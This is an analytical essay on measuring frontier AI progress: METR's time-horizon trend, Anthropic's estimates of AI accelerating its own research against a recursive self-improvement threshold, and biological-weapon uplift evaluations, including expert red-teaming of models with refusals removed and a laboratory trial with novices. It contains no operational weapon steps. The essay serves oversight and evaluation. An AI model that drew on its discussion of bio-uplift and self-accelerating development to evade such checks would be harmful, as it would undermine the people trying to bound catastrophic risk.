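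He estimated the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch AI's capability index into hours; METR did not measure them directly. The conversion assumes that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Any error in that rule grows when it is applied to models more capable than those used to derive it.

The two sides also time different people. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, while an employee who knows a company's code may do the same work up to ten times faster, a gap that Naam acknowledges. Allowing for the full tenfold difference leaves a discrepancy of three to four times. An 80% horizon exaggerates small differences in performance, though. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, a drop in a model's success rate from 80% to 67% shortens its 80% horizon by about the same factor.

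Naam's claim about slow growth also depends on the success rate he chose. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents improved from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting METR's formula to these figures gives:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
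|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 80% the horizon barely grows, as Naam says. At 50% it doubles about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's new suite but much faster than Naam's account suggests. The calculation is rough, especially at 80%, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. It also assumes that OpenAI's staff gave the agents similar work in both months. If they gave better agents harder tasks, the real improvement was larger.

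Naam's main point still holds after these corrections. Companies' own data are closer than any benchmark to the work people worry AI will automate, and they show models succeeding less often. But they are a poor basis for rejecting the trend, because they also show rapid growth at the 50% success level.

### How well the trend has forecast

The best defence of the time horizon is its forecasting record. Kwa argues that the original paper's important results were the long-run slope and the 2030 date it implied for a horizon of one work month (167 hours), and that the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors in individual task times have little effect on the doubling time. Naam himself calls some of the forecasts based on this work "stunningly accurate".

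In early 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR reported a horizon of about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. The new suite contains different tasks and the error margins are wide, but the old trend appears to have been too slow by at least a factor of two. By then Cotra had abandoned it and guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it, but that guess now looks too high.

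*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, was more accurate about the rate of growth. Its estimate of recent growth, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024, almost exactly matches a doubling time of 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power, but METR's November figure shows no sign of that yet.

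At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in about seven and a half months, in 2027 instead of 2030. Even if the forecast is right, AI could not necessarily replace an employee for a month. Kwa points out that the tasks behind the original trend were all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others.

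## Anthropic's measures of how far AI speeds up AI research

A time horizon describes how long a task a model can complete, but not whether AI is making the next AI arrive sooner. Many researchers fear such a loop, which they call recursive self-improvement (RSI), because each new model would help build a better one in less time, leaving its developer less time to check that it was safe. Anthropic has published several measures that bear on this danger:

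| Measure | Result | What it counts | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Over 80% in May 2026 | Code added to Anthropic's products and systems that Claude wrote | Company records |
| R&D Automation Index | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Training task | About 52 times | How much faster a model-training program runs after Claude rewrites it | Timed runs of one program |
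| Staff estimates | 4 times in March 2026, about 12 times in October | How much more employees think they get done with Claude | A survey and informal polls |
| Capability index | 1.9 times, as METR estimated in November 2026 | How much faster the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models are rising | Mostly private benchmarks |

Only the last row measures how fast the models themselves are improving. The other rows describe parts of the work that goes into them.

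### Code, tasks and opinions

Claude's share of the code has kept rising. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece from November, puts it above 90%. The share alone cannot show whether the company is producing more code. If people write as much as before and Claude's code is added to it, a share of 80% means the total is five times as large. If Claude only replaces code that people would have written, the total stays the same.

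Anthropic has also published how much code its developers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, The Decoder reports, they produced on average eight times as much as before coding agents arrived. This is hardly independent of the figure for Claude's share of the code, because if people wrote exactly as much as before, an eightfold rise would put that share at 87.5%. Neither figure measures whether the extra code was useful. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and concedes that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its employees' in late 2025.

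Faster coding speeds up research only as far as coding was holding it back. Researchers also choose what to try, wait for experiments to finish and argue about the results. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

If coding takes half of all research time and becomes eight times faster, research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time, research would be twice as fast.

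By the same formula, if work like the training task takes a tenth of research time and Claude does it 52 times faster, research speeds up by only 11%. Even this estimate is generous, because the 52-fold figure measures how much faster the finished program runs rather than how much time Claude saved researchers. The task also suits a model unusually well, since the model can time the program and see at once whether a change has helped.

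The R&D Automation Index is a more relevant measure because it covers research as well as code. However, its 26% figure excludes work that a person leads with a great deal of help from Claude, even though Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. The index also cannot be converted into a speedup. If people led as much work as before and Claude's share were all additional, total work would have grown by 35%, but if Claude took over work that people used to lead, total work may not have grown at all.

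Staff estimates do include assistance, but people judge their own productivity badly. In March, 130 employees took part in an internal survey, and their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower. By October, informal polls on the messaging service Slack gave an average of about 12 times for the best internal model, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

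Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had cited research in which people overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points, but it still defended surveys as an inexpensive way to learn something about AI companies from the inside.

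Anthropic had used a staff survey in its safety argument too. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

### A threshold defined by speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do, now has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models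 harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

To cross the threshold, AI must cause a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic tracks the rate with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index; METR calls Anthropic's version AECI.

Both indexes rest on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

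1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer fits all these numbers at once to the available results. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks, so the index can continue after any one benchmark saturates.

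*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Hugobowne's notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, describes an index built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to Epoch AI's public data, so Anthropic's index is not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic looks for an acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores over time before a break and another after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

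Suppose the index rose 15 points in a year, from 130 in October 2024 to 145 in October 2025. If it reaches 175 in October 2026, it will have risen 30 points in a year, double the earlier rate. At the earlier rate, it would have reached 175 in October 2027.

The ratio of two doesn't show what caused the faster progress. Claude may have helped researchers find better methods, but the company may also have hired more people, bought better data or started training its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Or it may have trained one model with far more computing power than usual, adding a one-time 15 points to the usual 15. After one year, that would look the same as a lasting doubling. In October 2027, the index would stand at 205 if the doubling lasted and at 190 if it was a single jump.

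The earlier rate matters just as much. A rise of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 15 but only 1.4 times a rate of 20, so a company that used to be unusually slow can seem to accelerate when it is only catching up.

### How the estimate reached 1.9

People were already arguing over such a jump in the spring. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took Anthropic's scores for Mythos Preview as a possible sign of a new, faster trend. But Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* pointed out that outside estimates on Epoch AI's public index put the same model on the existing trend. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

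In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR later calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

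The published estimates then climbed through the autumn:

| Published | Document | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 times |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling |
| Autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

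Much of the rise in the table more likely comes from differences in the data behind each estimate than from the company speeding up within weeks. The private indicator was already at 1.97 in August, and METR says the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw scores for three unreleased models. The report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The newsletter thezvi argues that, based on released models alone, one could still describe Mythos as a single step up followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models' scores kept rising after that step, which makes a lasting change in pace more likely.

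Even a careful analysis of only public models would therefore have produced a lower estimate of the rate. Outsiders can correct for this only when the company shares its unreleased scores, which come from tests that outsiders mostly cannot see.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. METR repeated its calculation with different methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version came out at around two. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's scores in earlier years were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the 1.4 figure would be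 the misleading one.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, through a different argument. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, that such runs usually bring a one-off gain, and that without this gain the trend is only 1.4 times as steep as before. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. That does not fully answer Ord, because one exceptionally large run could raise the trend line even if total compute grew at its old pace. But 1.4 is still an acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after checking it against public data.

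The index's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of exactly two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was firmer than the data could support, as "crossed" would have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This middle position is sensible because an early warning is of little use if the company waits for proof.

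### Most of the evidence is missing

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

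That 80% matters because the threshold counts only the speed-up caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. At the same share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI alone accounted for a doubling. The 80% is a rough guess, but the calculation shows why the headline 1.9 can't be compared directly with the threshold.

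The public can see only part of METR's reasoning about the cause. The timing fits, because the scores began to climb faster in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. In interviews, researchers described large gains, and one said promising discoveries came from being able to easily give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR also found early signs that Claude was doing research by itself. Timing and testimony are weak evidence of a cause, and they would fit a share of 40% about as well as 80%.

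METR had seen much more than this, including internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and had held about 15 interviews. Its full report to Anthropic ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to thezvi, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, such as shortages of computing power or data. METR could tell readers only that it had found no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months and was not confident of that.

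The redactions also helped determine which number became famous. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Ord that the benchmark scores were the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Critics and supporters have since argued mostly over the slope of the index, because it is the only evidence they can examine.

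Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason has some force, because if a faster race is the danger, publishing instructions for going faster would add to it. It explains less well why even METR's more detailed estimates of the acceleration had to stay vague, since knowing the size of the speed-up is different from knowing how to achieve it.

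METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. There is some reason to trust that judgement, since METR's team, according to thezvi, had not expected a substantial acceleration and shifted its view in response to the evidence. But the team's members disagreed with one another, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

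### How the finding changed people's estimates

Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic then stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, citing both its current pace and what it expected of its next models. Anthropic did not say what it would change, only that it was evaluating the implications.

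Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was much more likely within one or two years. Shlegeris put the chance that companies build it within the next year at about one in three. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, had already expected something like this and barely changed his view. The size of each person's reaction therefore depended as much on what that person had believed in October as on the strength of METR's evidence.

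Several readers compared the finding with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI research does not reach this speed until early 2027. 80,000 Hours and thezvi both conclude that reality is a few months ahead of the scenario. That is a fair reading of one milestone, but it is little evidence for the rest of the scenario, which depends on further acceleration. A rate that has doubled once may stay at its new level. In the worked example, the index rises by 30 points every year after the doubling, while a runaway loop would require the yearly rise to keep growing. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and considers even faster progress a significant risk, but its 1.9 describes a change that has already happened.

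A stronger objection for sceptics is that the index's benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and in its time-horizon update later that month it also found models weaker at work that a person has to judge. A company could double its rate of progress on checkable tasks while its models' research judgement improved no faster than before. People would then remain the bottleneck in choosing what to investigate.

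But the index can also miss real progress. METR points out that improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Easily checked work also makes up a good part of AI research, so doing it faster could speed up development of the next model even if law firms, for example, never saw the same gains.

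### Who gains from which number

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had a motive to understate it. Crossing the threshold brings burdensome duties, and legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) warned that the demands of being a public company could cloud decisions that might hurt its share price, such as delaying a risky model. Two weeks after METR's report, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing. Its employees, including those who estimate their own speed-up, hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion.

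High numbers are useful to Anthropic too, because investors like to hear that a company's productivity is rising fast. Rapid progress also supports the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who on 12 September urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. A cynic could note that Anthropic publicised the code share and the 26%, which trigger no obligations, and was most cautious about the only number that triggers any.

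The cynical reading fits the August report but little of what came after. Anthropic attached a warning to the code figures, invited METR in before the listing, and let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted the company's public statement. It then reported the crossing to investors. A wish to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping competitors explains the redactions at least as well as a wish to hide danger, though nobody outside the company can rule out the latter.

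METR has interests too. It takes no money from AI companies, but it can repeat a study like this only if a company gives it access again, which would tempt it to be gentle. Its donors and much of its audience worry about AI risk, which might make it more critical. The need for access does not seem to have softened the result, since METR publicly criticised its host on the point that mattered most.

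The Korea Times piece proposes making audits a legal requirement instead of relying on goodwill. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American companies to assess their internal financial controls and, in many cases, to have an independent auditor verify them. Similar rules for AI could require an audit of the most important safety controls. To check the acceleration estimate, an auditor would need the same level of access as METR, and the company could not have the right to decide which findings are made public.

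## Biological weapons risk: exam scores against trials with people

No developer can directly measure whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the only conclusive experiment would be a crime. Developers instead test related abilities and use the results to estimate uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both define their thresholds by what people could do with a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines High capability in biology as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical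 or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

### From an exam to a statement about risk

An exam score is several steps away from a claim about novices. The model has to know the relevant biology and convey it to someone who may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. That person has to turn the advice into a workable plan, carry it out by hand, and combine all the steps. Each kind of evidence covers only part of this chain:

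| Evidence | What evaluators do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Put expert-written questions to the model | Whether a novice could get the same answers and use them |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists work through dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help | Whether people without that expertise would benefit |
| Uplift trial on paper | Compare the plans people write with and without the model | Whether anyone could carry out the plans |
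| Laboratory trial | Compare what people achieve at the bench with and without the model | Whether they could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and complete a whole project |

Knowledge tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that cannot answer the questions cannot give users the answers, so a low score is reassuring if the evaluators got the model's best performance. A high score removes that reassurance but does not show that the model is dangerous. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI* that their organisation, which builds many of the biology tests that developers use, has shifted from testing a model's knowledge of biology to testing whether it expands people's ability to do harm.

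### OpenAI's rating for ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, a rating no earlier OpenAI product had received. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but that it was taking a precautionary approach.

The knowledge tests gave conflicting results. On 350 questions about virology experiments, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, but even GPT-4o, which was more than a year old, beat the human average of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than any other model but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. If the criterion had been beating human experts, GPT-4o would have been rated High based on the virology test, but ChatGPT agent would not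 have been rated High based on the procedures test.

OpenAI also relied on people who had worked with the model. Eight members of SecureBio found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier o3, but better at tasks that required gathering information from many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this comparison probably exaggerates the improvement.

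Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The clearest evidence of uplift therefore concerned people more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition.

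OpenAI did not base its decision on any single result. It said that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. That praise seems deserved, since definitive evidence that a model helps attackers might come only from an attack.

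### How "cannot rule out" becomes "can"

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It later explained that it did so because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model drew on uplift trials in planning how to acquire a weapon, as well as red-teaming and automated tests. In August 2025 OpenAI applied its precautionary High rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence.

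"We cannot rule out that the model can help a novice" is a weaker claim than "the model has shown that it can", and it can become true simply because a test has become too easy. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new model could help a novice at 10%. A model with that ability would always pass the developer's exam, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the chance rises only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 16%, so the developer cannot rule out the danger even though it is still unlikely.

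Adding safeguards at 16% may well be right when the possible harm is enormous. But a reader who takes that decision as proof that the model has the ability will greatly overestimate how much the developer knows.

Some of the press coverage made this mistake. Fortune (2025) wrote that the High rating means ChatGPT agent "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left the uncertainty out of its headline, although its opening sentence includes "might raise". OpenAI's label added to the confusion, because "High capability" sounds like a finding even when OpenAI states below it that it has not established the capability.

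### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

When OpenAI published that rating, a much more direct test was already under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off and included two that had prompted precautionary decisions: Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from 7 August.

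Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, in advance.

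Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded, but even this narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

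The experts and experienced forecasters the team had surveyed expected much higher completion rates for the core tasks, 27% in the AI group and 12% in the internet group. They overestimated both the novices' ability and the benefit of the models.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

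The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that might welcome a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind assessment also make a biased result less likely.

### Why the null result settles so little

So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI models cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

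Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates. They calculate that if the models had really doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, from about 6.6% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group, for a 90% chance of detection with a one-sided 5% test, is

*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

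Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The answer is about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part.

The team also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result.

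For the core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would mean about two more successes per hundred people who try. The trial did not measure how many people would try or how much damage one success could do, and whether the increase is alarming depends on both.

The trial's estimate of 1.42 does not establish whether the models of 2025 were safe or dangerous. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, and a determined attacker might learn to use AI better than the participants, who had four hours of training. But participants also had a laboratory ready for them and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have carried out a whole project on their own.

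Later work has made the trial less reassuring about current models. One explanation for the null result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models had frequently given wrong advice and that newer models give better advice. Some of the barrier may therefore have been the quality of the models. But the comparison measures what the models know, and only another trial could show how much the better advice helps novices.

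*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, a task experts had expected beginners to find hard. But very few participants completed the whole core sequence, which is evidence against the claim.

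### Anthropic's two decisions on Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July, and it later deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CB-1 protections.

For CB-1, Anthropic relied largely on automated tests and on Mythos 5.1 being generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already treated as CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which experts averaged 0.22. It did not reach even the "low concern" level on another automated test, which Anthropic plans to retire because it doubts that a good score means the resulting designs would work.

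Anthropic states its conclusion more firmly in the executive summary than in the body of the document. In the body, after reporting these results, it concludes that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold". It adds that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, and that nobody can be fully confident whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". A journalist who read only the summary could quote it accurately and still report that the ability had been demonstrated.

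For CB-2, the automated results again suggested high risk. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 specialists who attempted the same biological design task. But it calls such tests "necessary but not sufficient", and it relied mainly on expert judgement to decide that the model falls short of CB-2.

The experts rated the model's help from 0, no more useful than a textbook, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, which indicates that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. Reviewers complained that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, produced overoptimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

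The judgments of three chemists who disagree this widely are weak evidence for a decision about catastrophic risk. The experts also mostly worked with an earlier version of the model that lacked its safety training. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

A planning exercise gave a more worrying result. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to develop a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those with general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This resembles what CB-2 describes, where a model substitutes for scarce expertise. But Anthropic reports no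 comparison team that worked without the model, so the exercise cannot measure uplift.

When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold, it assumes the model has for CB-1 but not for CB-2. Its CB-2 decision would have been much harder to defend under the "cannot rule out" standard it used for Claude Opus 4. The inconsistency matters less in practice because Anthropic also restricted access to the model's more advanced biological abilities. That restriction was sensible given the uncertainty, though the model's label does not reflect it.

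The wording of the threshold also affects which models cross it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's policy used to describe CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that saves experts meaningful time helps such a team even if it cannot replace a leading specialist. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 despite judging that, without safeguards, it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That decision is easier to justify under the new wording.

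### What the developers' reports left out

Outsiders can check these judgements only if developers explain their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 details that a report on chemical and biological tests should contain, such as the number of questions and how people scored on them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the standard to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers published all three before the standard existed.

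Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at least partly met. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk. The last omission seriously weakens a claim that the developer "cannot rule out" danger, because readers cannot tell whether any plausible score would have done so.

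Leaving out details can make a model look less dangerous. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, though the experts had taken one of the tests in a harder format, which made Gemini look better by comparison. OpenAI used an easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 in the harder format, so o3's improvement over o1 didn't show in OpenAI's chart.

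Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies and considered the companies' objections before publishing. They acknowledge that others could reasonably judge some criteria differently. Their comparison covers only benchmarks, while Anthropic's later decision on CB-2 rested mainly on red-teaming. Righetti is also a senior author on the laboratory trial, so the two studies are not fully independent.

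A fully documented test can still fail to support a developer's conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found inadequate support for the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Outside organisations supplied tests of Mythos 5.1's biological abilities and graded some of the work, but Anthropic's system card cites no independent review of the CB-2 decision.

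### Why exams outnumber trials

Knowledge tests tend to raise perceived risk, because models beat human experts on many of them and the comparison is easy to quote. The laboratory trial lowered perceived risk. Red-teaming can raise or lower it. Experts' reports of uplift supported OpenAI's caution about ChatGPT agent, while experts' complaints about Mythos 5.1 kept that model below CB-2.

Developers publish far more exam results than trial results, mostly for practical reasons. They can test each new version of a model on a few hundred questions, whereas the trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. Two new models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. If a developer waited for such a trial before every release, its competitors would release newer models before the results were ready.

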